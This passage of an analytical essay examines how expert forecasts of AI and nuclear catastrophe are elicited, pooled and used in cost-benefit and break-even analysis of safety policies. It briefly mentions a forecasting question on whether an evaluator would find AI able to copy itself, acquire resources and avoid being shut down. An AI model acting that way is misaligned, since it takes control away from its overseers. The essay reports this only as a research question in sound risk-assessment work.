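| Answers as "1 in X" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The everyday examples could include rolling a five with a die, and the rare ones being killed by lightning. Each group would see its examples in the same format as its answers, so the chance of being killed by lightning would appear as 1 in 300,000 for one group and about 0.0003% for another. The public survey compared percentages with odds that came with examples, but did not include percentages with rare examples or odds with everyday ones. Comparing all four groups would show how much difference the format makes by itself.

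Each participant would give the probability of catastrophe without the policy and with it. After some unrelated questions, and without seeing their earlier answers, they would give the number by which the policy would multiply the risk. Half would answer the multiplier question first, in case the order matters. Someone who gives probabilities of 0.1% without the policy and 0.01% with it, but a multiplier of 0.5, has contradicted themselves, because their probabilities imply a multiplier of 0.1.

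Some contradictions would occur even if the format stayed the same, because people who answer the same question twice rarely give exactly the same number. The researchers could measure this by asking some participants the same questions in the same format a few weeks later. Format matters only to the extent that answers differ more between formats than between repetitions.

A test of baselines would need many experts because their estimates vary so much. Suppose the standard deviation of their forecasts is 1.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 30. Comparing two groups of 25 could then detect a change in the average baseline only if it was roughly sevenfold or more. With 272 experts, the number in the Delphi study of AI risks, comparing two groups of 136 could detect a change of a little over twofold. Either sample would be large enough to detect an effect similar in size to the one in the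 public survey. Checking whether each person's multiplier matches their probabilities would take fewer people, because it compares each person's own answers and so cancels out disagreements about the baseline.

If the baselines changed between groups but the multipliers didn't, researchers could trust experts' relative reductions more than their absolute ones. If the multipliers changed too, neither measure would be reliable without further work. If the mismatches were concentrated among people with very low baselines, it would be better to ask these sceptics for a multiplier.

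The researchers could also ask participants to resolve their contradictions. Baron recommends asking for the same judgement in reverse and having people answer again when the two don't match. For an AI policy, this could mean telling participants what their multiplier implies ("you said the policy would halve a risk of 0.1%, which leaves 0.05%, but you also said 0.01%") and asking which number they want to change. Someone who keeps the multiplier and corrects the probability probably thinks about the policy in relative terms, while someone who insists on 0.01% may have a definite view about how dangerous the world would be with the policy in place and have only guessed the multiplier.

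## How should answers be combined and reported when baselines differ?

Researchers have to summarize perhaps a hundred pairs of probabilities in a few numbers, and they often report a median for each measure. Even if every expert answers consistently, the median baseline multiplied by the median relative reduction can be more than ten times the median absolute reduction. The same multiplication gives the correct absolute reduction when applied to one person's answers.

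### Why medians don't multiply

The nuclear experts' median baseline was 5%, and their median relative reduction for the test ban was 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.5 percentage points, but Williams and colleagues report a median absolute reduction of 0.05. The table repeats the calculation for the other policies and adds the share of experts who expected each one to make no difference.

| Policy | Experts expecting no effect | Product of the medians | Reported median |
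|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 4% | 2.5 pp | 2 pp |
| Crisis communications network | 11% | 1.25 pp | 0.85 pp |
| Failsafe reviews | 22% | 1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 22% | 1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| End to president's sole authority | 28% | 0.5 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Nuclear test ban | 39% | 0.5 pp | 0.05 pp |
| End to production of weapons material | 42% | 0.45 pp | 0.01 pp |

The product is always too large, and the excess grows with the share of experts who expected no effect. Five hypothetical experts are enough to reproduce the test ban figures.

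| Expert | Baseline | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 pp |
| B | 1% | 10% | 0.1 pp |
| C | 5% | 0% | 0 pp |
| D | 10% | 0% | 0 pp |
| E | 30% | 20% | 6 pp |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 0.05 pp |

The median baseline is C's, the median relative reduction is B's and the median absolute reduction is A's. Each median is correct, but no expert holds all three views.

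In the real survey, 39% of the experts thought the test ban would do nothing, so the median is one of the smaller reductions above zero. In percentage points, the smaller reductions come mostly from experts with very low baselines. An expert with a baseline of 0.5% who expects a 10% relative reduction would give the reported median of 0.05 points.

### The rule for averages

Unlike medians, means follow an exact rule. Let bᵢ be the baseline of expert i and rᵢ the relative reduction that expert expects, and let b̄ and r̄ be the means for the group. The covariance of the two is the mean of (bᵢ − b̄)(rᵢ − r̄). It is positive if people with high baselines tend to expect larger relative reductions and negative if they tend to expect smaller ones. Multiplying out the brackets gives

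covariance = mean of bᵢrᵢ − b̄r̄ − b̄r̄ + b̄r̄ = mean of bᵢrᵢ − b̄r̄

Since bᵢrᵢ is expert i's absolute reduction,

mean absolute reduction = mean baseline × mean relative reduction + covariance

The covariance can matter more than anything else in the formula. For example, two groups of equal size with baselines of 20% and 0.12% have a mean baseline of 10.06%. The mean relative reduction is 50% in every row of the table.

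| Concerned group expects | Sceptics expect | Product of the means | Covariance | Mean absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.03 pp | 0 | 5.03 pp |
| 10% | 90% | 5.03 pp | −3.98 pp | 1.05 pp |
| 90% | 10% | 5.03 pp | +3.98 pp | 9.01 pp |

The three cases would look identical in a report that gave only the two means, even though the policy removes more than eight times as much probability when the concerned group is the one that believes in it.

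The 2023 debate on AI gives some idea of the covariance in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of existential catastrophe if various events happened by 2030, and calculated from the other answers the probability if they didn't. Several of the events were policies, and the table shows three of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median, without and with | Relative reduction | Sceptics' median, without and with | Relative reduction |
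|---|---|---|---|---|
| International pause in AI development for at least six months | 21.75%, 9% | 59% | 0.10%, 0.09% | 10% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 22.22%, 17% | 23% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 17% |
| US law requiring tests before release | 21%, 21% | 0% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 0% |

If we treat the medians for a pause as the answers of two people, the mean absolute reduction is 6.4 percentage points. Multiplying the mean baseline by the mean relative reduction gives only 3.7 points, because the covariance between the two is positive. These are rough estimates of a pause's effect, since participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most of them also considered what the event would reveal about the world. The sceptics' 10% also depends heavily on rounding.

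Researchers sometimes have to ignore the covariance. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts how particular events would change their estimates of extinction risk. The experts had answered different sets of questions, so for one diagram the researchers multiplied the whole group's mean baseline of 17% by the average risk ratio for each event. They warn that average ratios sometimes lead to quite different conclusions from scores calculated person by person. This method is especially unreliable for events that increase the risk. A sceptic whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% has a risk ratio of 10, and multiplying a baseline of 17% by 10 gives 170%.

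### Three ways to pool baselines

To pool a group's forecasts into a single baseline, people can take the mean or the median, or convert each forecast to log odds, average those and convert back. Averaging log odds is the same as multiplying everyone's odds together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of people.

Rosenberg and colleagues list the final forecasts of all 22 participants in the 2023 debate, so we can compare the pooling methods on real answers. The table also shows the pooled forecast each method would produce with a policy in place, if every participant thought that policy would halve the risk.

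| Pooling method | Baseline | Risk with the policy | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.9% | 6.0% | 6.0 pp |
| Median | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.1 pp |
| Average log odds | 1.2% | 0.55% | 0.64 pp |

All 22 people agree about the relative effect, yet the pooled absolute reduction varies more than ninefold depending on the pooling method. Averaging log odds also changes the relative reduction slightly, to 54%, because halving a high probability more than halves its odds. None of these baselines is a good estimate of AI risk, because the organisers chose the participants for their disagreement.

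A few participants can substantially change either the median or the mean. The median of 2.2% lies between the highest sceptic's forecast and the lowest concerned participant's, so it depends on how many people the organisers invited from each side. Two more concerned participants with forecasts above 9% would have raised it to 5.7%. The mean depends on the highest forecasts, because one participant's forecast of 55% adds more than ten times as much to it as all eleven sceptics' forecasts combined.

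Averages of log odds depend heavily on very small forecasts, and a single forecast of zero makes the pooled risk zero. One sceptic corrected a typing error that had made their forecast a thousand times too low. Uncorrected, the error would have cut the pooled risk from 1.2% to 0.9%, with almost no effect on the mean and none on the median. Another sceptic raised their forecast from 0.000001% to 0.0001% during the project, taking the last step "with frankly very little in the way of logic". That changes the log odds as much as going from 20% to 96%.

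Williams and colleagues chose the median for the nuclear survey because it is simple and outliers hardly affect it. In their earlier work, it had also never given the highest or lowest estimate among the pooling methods they compared, and it falls in the middle here too. That makes it a sensible summary of a group's beliefs, but not necessarily the right probability to act on.

### Should the highest baselines dominate?

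*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers somebody who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is the 5.5% average.

The case for the mean is easier to see with a larger disagreement. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today, and another says one in a trillion. Averaging their log odds gives about one in a million, which would make the bridge seem safe enough to drive across. But we should stay off it unless we're almost certain the pessimistic engineer is wrong.

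By this argument, concerned experts should dominate the average even if nobody trusts them more than the sceptics. With equal weight on baselines of 20% and 0.12%, the concerned group supplies 99.4% of the mean. If the sceptics are right, even a perfect policy can remove only 0.12 percentage points of risk, so it hardly matters whether they think a particular policy would work. Their baseline would contribute more to the average than the concerned group's only if we were more than 99.4% sure that the sceptics were right.

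One objection is that experts may each have part of the relevant evidence. Their views aren't usually rival theories of which exactly one is correct, and the mean discards most of the sceptics' evidence. If the sceptical group had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the mean would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%. The mean is also easy to manipulate. In a survey of 100 people whose mean would otherwise be 1%, one person who answers 99% nearly doubles it.

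In two large comparisons on questions that had already been settled, averaging the log odds of forecasts was more accurate than taking their mean or median. But this may not carry over to questions on which experts disagree by a factor of 100, and nobody can check which method works best for extinction.

A more theoretical argument for averaging log odds concerns new evidence. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds should presumably double too. Averaging log odds gives this result, but if we average the probabilities 20% and 0.12% instead, the pooled odds rise only 1.8-fold. This is less of a problem for the mean than it seems, because evidence that one expert expected and the other didn't should also change how much we trust each of them, and neither method allows for that if the weights stay equal.

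The argument for the mean seems stronger when estimating how much probability a policy removes, provided that somebody chooses the weights deliberately. Giving each respondent equal weight leaves that choice to whoever decided how many people to invite from each side. A reader who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right would get a baseline of 2.1%, and a policy that halves the risk would remove 1.05 percentage points. That reduction is about a fifth of what equal weights would give, though 95% of it still comes from the concerned group's estimate.

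### Measuring how far a question would close the gap

High baselines also have the most influence when researchers measure disagreement in percentage points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the answer to one of the best questions from the 2023 debate should narrow a gap of roughly 20 points by about 1 point. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

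If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it is no, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.8%. The sceptic's estimate would increase tenfold while the concerned participant's would drop by only 9%, but the drop is larger in percentage points (2.2 versus 0.9).

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. They define the disagreement between two people as the improvement that each would expect from adopting the other's forecast, supposing that the other is right, and add the two improvements together. For forecasts a and b, the sum simplifies to

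disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The measure is therefore the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so sceptics' changes of mind have much more influence. The table starts from forecasts of 20% and 0.12%.

| Change of mind | Fall in the gap in percentage points | Fall in the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant goes from 20% to 10% | 50% | 58% |
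| Sceptic goes from 0.12% to 1.2% | 5% | 46% |

The researchers illustrate the METR question with two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake's estimate of the risk is 0.2%, which would rise to 0.22% if the answer is yes and fall to 0.196% if it is no. Yael's is 22.9%, which would rise to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%. Blake gives a 15% chance of a yes and Yael gives 31.5%. The score is calculated with 22.2%, the probability found by averaging their log odds.

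The pair's disagreement, measured by the logarithmic score, should fall by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a 1.2-point reduction in the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two forecasts, but calculating the reduction directly from the forecasts gives about 1.0 point. Nearly all of it comes from Yael, whose expected forecast falls by 1.04 points, while Blake's rises by about a thousandth of a point.

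Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the two possible forecasts average 22.9%, the same as Yael's current forecast, so Yael doesn't expect to become less worried. The two must match for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. The gap is expected to narrow only because the score uses a lower chance of a yes than Yael does. If Yael is right about that chance, the expected gap in percentage points doesn't shrink.

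### How medicine reports effects at different baselines

GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, gives medicine a standard way to report effects without pooling baselines. *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2013) describes summary tables that give both relative and absolute effects for up to seven outcomes. Researchers first combine the trials to estimate a relative effect, then apply it to one or more baseline risks. According to *Core GRADE 6*, these baseline risks should come from studies representative of the patients in question.

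Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of compression stockings on long flights. In nine trials, stockings multiplied the risk of a symptomless blood clot in a deep vein by 0.10. For passengers at low risk, this means a fall from 10 cases per 1,000 to 1. For those at high risk, such as people who have had a clot before, it means a fall from 30 per 1,000 to 3. (The table itself gives 20 and 2, but its footnote says 30, which also fits the range printed beside it.)

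The relative effect can differ between groups. In another of their examples, taking probiotics with antibiotics multiplies the risk of diarrhoea by 0.41 in children under five and by 0.81 in older children, so each group has its own row.

A survey of experts could use this layout. The table applies the nuclear experts' median risk ratio of 0.5 for all six policies to the median and quartiles of their baselines. The ranges come from the middle half of their risk ratios, 0.2 to 0.69.

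| If the baseline is | Risk with all six policies | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% (0.2% to 0.7%) | 0.5 pp (0.3 to 0.8) |
| 5% | 2.5% (1% to 3.5%) | 2.5 pp (1.6 to 4) |
| 18.5% | 9.3% (3.7% to 12.8%) | 9.3 pp (5.7 to 14.8) |

Readers can use the row closest to their own estimate of the risk, so nobody has to decide whose baseline is correct. But several assumptions that justify this method in medicine don't hold for experts' beliefs.

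A GRADE table either assumes the same relative effect at every baseline it lists or gives separate effects. Experts' estimates of the relative effect may depend on the same beliefs as their baselines. Someone with a baseline of 1% might therefore have good reason to reject the 50% reduction in the first row, because that estimate comes mostly from people who think the risk is higher.

A passenger who has had a clot before also knows to read the high-risk row. But experts' baselines are competing estimates of the same risk, and no study can show which one is right.

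Schünemann and colleagues note that the ranges in their tables leave out uncertainty about the baseline. That may be acceptable when the baseline is estimated from data on thousands of passengers. But in the 2023 debate, the group medians differed by a factor of 167, so a range based only on the relative effect would leave out most of the uncertainty about the absolute effect.

### What a survey should publish

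A survey of AI policies would be most useful if it published each person's baseline alongside that person's risk under each policy. Anyone could then calculate the covariance, try different weights or see whether sceptics expect smaller relative reductions. Separate lists of baselines and policy effects wouldn't be enough, because they don't show which answers came from the same person. Each row should include the person's group but doesn't need their name. Rosenberg and colleagues come close to this standard by publishing a package of data and code as well as the list of individual forecasts.

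The data should include the answers that the researchers excluded, with the reason for each exclusion. Williams and colleagues dropped incoherent forecasts from the nuclear survey. These were fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but a third of the participants had at least one dropped.

For readers who only want a summary, researchers should calculate each person's relative and absolute reductions before averaging. They can then publish the mean and median of the baseline and of both reductions, along with the shares of people who expect no effect or an increase in risk. If groups have very different baselines, they should report each group separately.

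People who give a baseline of zero drop out of the relative results, so the survey should state how many there were.

Dividing the mean absolute reduction by the mean baseline gives a relative reduction that can include everyone, since people who answer zero add nothing to either total. But it gives most weight to people with high baselines. When the concerned group expects a 10% relative reduction and the sceptics expect 90%, the result is 10.5%, while the ordinary mean of the relative reductions is 50%. Researchers should therefore publish both.

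It would also help to ask people who answer zero whether they think a catastrophe is impossible or just too unlikely to put a number on. Those who choose "too unlikely" can still say whether a policy would halve the risk.

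## Which measure does a cost-effectiveness decision need?

A government deciding whether to pay for an AI policy needs the absolute reduction, because the policy's expected benefit is the probability it removes multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause:

expected benefit = absolute reduction × loss avoided

The policy is worth having if this is greater than its cost. Other decisions need less information, or different information.

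### Matching the measure to the decision

Suppose an official can afford only one of two laws, which cost the same and address the same catastrophe. One would remove 30% of the risk and the other 20%. The first is better whatever the baseline risk, because the baseline and the potential loss are the same for both. If the costs differed, the official could divide each law's percentage by its cost and still compare the two without knowing the baseline. However, this shows only which law is better, not whether either is worth its cost.

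The nuclear survey suggests that people with different baselines can agree on such rankings. Williams and colleagues asked each participant to rank nine policies by how much they would like a non-profit group campaigning for each policy to receive $500 million. Six of the nine were the policies that everyone assessed. By average rank, the experts and the superforecasters put those six in the same order, with the crisis communications network first, although the experts' median baseline was five times the superforecasters'.

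The baseline no longer cancels out when the choice is between policies that address different risks. Suppose a charity can spend the same amount on either an AI policy that would halve the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI or a biosecurity policy that would cut the chance of one from engineered pandemics by a tenth. If the pandemic risk is 3%, the biosecurity policy removes 0.3 percentage points. The AI policy removes 10 points if the AI risk is 20%, but only 0.06 if it is 0.12%. The charity should therefore choose the AI policy in the first case and the biosecurity policy in the second. The relative reductions are the same in both cases, so the charity can't choose based on them alone.

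Whether to allow an activity depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after a policy takes effect. If a regulator will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, halving a 20% risk isn't nearly enough, because 10% remains, while a 0.12% risk is acceptable without being halved. The policy that halves the 20% risk might still be excellent value for money. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a guide to a model by the economist Charles Jones, describes a similar decision about how much existential risk to tolerate in order to deploy AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast. The answer depends on the benefits of AI as well as the danger, so no fixed limit on residual risk would suit everyone.

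### What $500 million might achieve

The nuclear survey's medians are enough for a rough calculation of cost-effectiveness. The money would pay for a campaign, so its effect on the risk depends on how much it raises the chance that governments adopt the policy:

expected deaths averted = rise in chance of adoption × absolute reduction × deaths in a catastrophe

The table applies this to the crisis communications network, counting 10 million deaths, the minimum for a catastrophe in the survey.

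| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in chance of adoption | 10 pp | 8 pp |
| Absolute reduction if adopted | 0.85 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Absolute reduction from the campaign | 0.085 pp | 0.008 pp |
| Expected deaths averted | 8,500 | 800 |
| Cost per death averted | $59,000 | $625,000 |

The two costs differ by a factor of nearly 11, mostly because the absolute reductions differ. The groups' estimates of the campaign's effect on the chance of adoption are much closer.

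These figures are only illustrative because they come from multiplying medians. Williams and colleagues also calculated how many times more likely each person thought adoption would be with the funding. The median was 1.4 for experts and 1.3 for superforecasters. Their median chances of adoption without the funding were 15% and 10%, so these multipliers give rises of only 6 and 3 percentage points. The cost per death then becomes about $98,000 using the experts' medians and $1.7 million using the superforecasters'.

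With medians, the ranking of two campaigns can even depend on whether we use relative or absolute reductions. The experts' medians imply that the same money would raise the chance of failsafe reviews by 15 points. If we multiply by the median relative reductions, the campaign for failsafe reviews removes 3% of the risk and the one for the network removes 2.5%. With the median absolute reductions, the network campaign removes more, 0.085 points compared with 0.075. This can't happen with one person's answers, because both of that person's relative reductions apply to the same baseline.

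The calculation also leaves out what governments would spend on building and running the network, so it understates the cost. It understates the benefit too, because it counts only the minimum of 10 million deaths.

US agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this value at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. At that value, for example, 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying.

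By that standard, the campaign is well worth its cost on either group's estimate. The superforecasters' cost per death is less than a twentieth of the official value, and the experts' is less than a two-hundredth. Their disagreement would change the decision only for a funder whose limit was between $59,000 and $625,000 per death.

That comparison counts deaths anywhere in the world, which US agencies don't normally do. Under Circular A-4, the government's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, agencies should focus on benefits to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). A 2023 revision gave more weight to international effects, but according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

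If Americans made up 3.7% of the dead, roughly their share of the world's population in the 2030s, averting one American death would cost $1.6 million on the experts' figures and $17 million on the superforecasters'. The official value of $14.2 million lies between the two, so the groups would now reach opposite decisions. But the superforecasters' cost would fall below the official value if Americans made up more than 4.4% of the dead. That seems likely in a war between Russia and NATO, the conflict participants thought most likely to cause a catastrophe.

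### Break-even analysis

Instead of estimating a policy's benefit, an analyst can work out the smallest benefit that would justify its cost. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, says that US agencies often use this method, called break-even analysis, when they lack the information to quantify a benefit. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends it to agencies with serious gaps in their knowledge. For a policy that reduces the risk of catastrophe,

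break-even absolute reduction = cost / loss

and, since the absolute reduction is the baseline multiplied by the relative reduction,

break-even baseline = cost / (loss × relative reduction)

The second formula gives the minimum baseline at which people who agree about the relative effect should support the policy. The table assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans and values each life at $14.2 million, so the loss is about $4,700 trillion.

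| Cost of policy | Break-even absolute reduction | Break-even baseline if it halves the risk | Break-even baseline if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0002 pp | 0.0004% | 0.002% |
| $400 billion | 0.009 pp | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| $3.1 trillion | 0.07 pp | 0.13% | 0.66% |

The most expensive policy costs about 1% of US output for ten years. If each of the three policies would halve the risk, somebody with a baseline of 20% should support all of them. Somebody with a baseline of 0.12% should support the two less expensive ones and narrowly reject the third. The second person would support the third policy too if their baseline rose by about a tenth, while the first would reject it only if their baseline fell below 0.13%.

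They may also disagree about the relative effect. If the sceptic thinks the policies would remove only a tenth of the risk, their break-even baseline for the third policy is 0.66%, more than five times their actual baseline. Persuading them that the policy works better might then be easier than persuading them that AI is more dangerous.

A policy that could backfire has a break-even baseline risk even if it costs nothing. The testing law, which halves the risk but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in an otherwise safe future, breaks even at a baseline of 0.2%. Anyone with a lower baseline should oppose it.

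Sunstein says the method is most useful when an agency can put lower or upper bounds on the uncertain quantity. If the break-even baseline is below every credible estimate of the risk, the policy passes without anyone having to settle on an estimate. In the 2023 debate, however, the final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, and every break-even baseline in the table lies inside that range. The forecaster who gave 0.0001% would reject even the $10 billion policy. The method still narrows the disagreement to whether the risk exceeds a policy's break-even baseline.

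The break-evens would be higher if the calculation discounted future benefits, as official analyses do. At 3% a year, preventing a death in 30 years counts 41% as much as preventing one today, so every break-even in the table would be about 2.4 times as high if the catastrophe were expected in 30 years.

The value of a statistical life also becomes misleading when the absolute reduction is large. At $14.2 million per life, a reduction of 10 percentage points would be worth $1.4 million to each American, more than most people could pay. Small reductions don't have this problem, but someone who puts the baseline risk at 20% can't work out how much the country should spend simply by multiplying the reduction by the value of a statistical life.

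### How two published models treat policy effects

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume an absolute reduction directly. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of one in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% in the next decade. They propose a set of measures that would cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research.

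They assume that these measures would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To argue that this is plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of possible worlds that reflects our uncertainty about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of Americans, so the reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the official range they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, well above the cost.

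The measures would therefore break even if they removed about 0.06 percentage points of risk. That is 3% of a baseline of 1.85% but a third of a baseline ten times lower, and the measures couldn't remove that much from a baseline below 0.06%. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. They have no data for either figure, and readers with lower baselines can't easily adapt the figures, because the chapter doesn't assume that the measures remove a particular share of the risk.

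The AI measures look cheaper when assessed separately, because most of the cost goes on preventing pandemics and they account for at most $10 billion of it. Under the same cautious assumptions, they would break even if they reduced the decade's risk from AI by about 0.0015 percentage points. Someone who put that risk at 0.01% would need them to remove 15% of it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a relative effect instead. If the country spends a share x of its output each year on reducing the danger, the risk of extinction becomes

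risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

where δ₀ is the baseline, φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. The part in square brackets is the risk ratio, which is the same at every baseline for a given level of spending.

In the main version of Jones's model, the danger comes ten years from now, the baseline probability of catastrophe is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and counts only people who are already alive. His model also accounts for each extra dollar of spending hurting more as people have less left to live on, so it can handle large reductions in risk, which simple multiplication cannot. The best level of spending depends heavily on the baseline.

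| Baseline | Best annual spending | Residual risk | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing | 0.1% | 0 pp | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of output | 0.39% | 0.11 pp | 22% |
| 1% | 15.8% of output | 0.67% | 0.33 pp | 33% |
| 2% | 23.2% of output | 1.20% | 0.80 pp | 40% |

The relative reduction rises with the baseline because people who see more danger have reason to spend more, even though they agree about what each level of spending would do. A survey that described its policies as vaguely as the Delphi study did might find the same pattern just because the more worried experts imagined a bigger programme. The survey could avoid this by stating a budget.

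Jones's equation implies that the first dollar just pays for itself at a baseline risk of about 0.24%. People on either side of that figure should therefore make opposite decisions, even if they agree completely about relative effects. But the result that sceptics should spend nothing depends on Jones's assumption that the first billion dollars is only slightly more effective than the next. If a few cheap measures would do a lot of good, even people with baselines well below 0.24% should pay for them.

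Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want action. That is true in his model, where 1% is easily enough. But the simulations drew the baseline uniformly from 0% to 2%, so only about an eighth of them started below 0.24%. If half had used sceptics' baselines, zero spending would have been best much more often. The assumptions about effectiveness, which matter as much as the baseline, are not based on evidence about actual AI safety programmes.

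### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use any of these baselines. They say there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they regard the resulting forecasts as guesses that vary by orders of magnitude.

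They argue that relying on forecasters with good records in other areas doesn't solve the problem, because those records are weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure from their logarithmic scores which was better.

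The number is so large mainly because luck affects the two sets of questions differently. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Researchers could conceivably run a test of that size, but it would provide little evidence about how well someone forecasts AI risk, because a person who judges the chance of rare floods or coups well may have no special insight into superintelligence.

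Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. An overestimate matters in cost-benefit analysis, where even a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify drastic measures. They also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies more strongly to a ban on releasing certain AI models than to a grant for safety research, though taxpayers have to pay for the grant.

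The objection still applies if experts state only relative effects. An official who knows that a policy would halve the risk can rank it against other policies but can't tell whether it is worth $10 billion. If experts don't give a baseline, the official has to guess one, and may do so without noticing, like the hospital patients who seemed to assume that everyone would get the disease.

The relative effect may be just as speculative as the baseline. Engineers can plant faults in AI systems and measure how many a safety test catches, which is better evidence than anyone has for the probability of extinction. But they can't measure what share of catastrophes would begin with such a fault. Experts who agree that a policy would halve the risk may all be making the same mistake, and nobody will find out if governments never adopt the policy. An error leaves the relative effect unchanged only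 if it multiplies the risk by the same factor with and without the policy.

Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She argues that stating probabilities shows what people disagree about. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack only a 1% chance, so their estimate rises to one in a thousand. The second had expected it, so their estimate rises only to 10.2%.

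The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance that an attack causes catastrophe imply an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The mistake partly supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily people can produce precise numbers that don't reflect a coherent view, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

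The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) similarly defends forecasts of nuclear war, which also vary enormously. It argues that they vary mainly because experts disagree profoundly about how wars escalate, that forecasting reveals this disagreement rather than creating it, and that the forecasts can still guide policies to reduce the risk. This is a good reason to collect forecasts, but a government still has to decide which experts to believe, even when it knows why they disagree.

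Break-even analysis is a stronger reply, because it shows how wrong the forecasts must be to change a decision. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. On the figures in the break-even table, a $10 billion policy that halves the risk would be worth its cost unless that forecast were almost 900 times too high. A $3.1 trillion policy with the same effect would not be worth its cost if the forecast were three times too high. The objection is therefore much more serious for expensive policies than for cheap ones, if the estimate of the relative effect is roughly right.

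*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* tries to avoid forecasting catastrophe. It argues that precautions and urgent research are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Many people who disagree about the probability of extinction could accept this argument. But a government couldn't use it to decide whether to spend $10 billion or $3 trillion, because it includes no estimate of how much any precaution would reduce the risk.

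A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also objects that AI has no natural baseline. We can imagine a world that takes no steps to limit climate change, but companies already try to make AI controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. A forecast of what would happen without any safety work would therefore describe a world that nobody expects. This is a problem for measuring the total effect of safety work, but not for assessing a single law, because companies' ordinary efforts would continue with or without the law.

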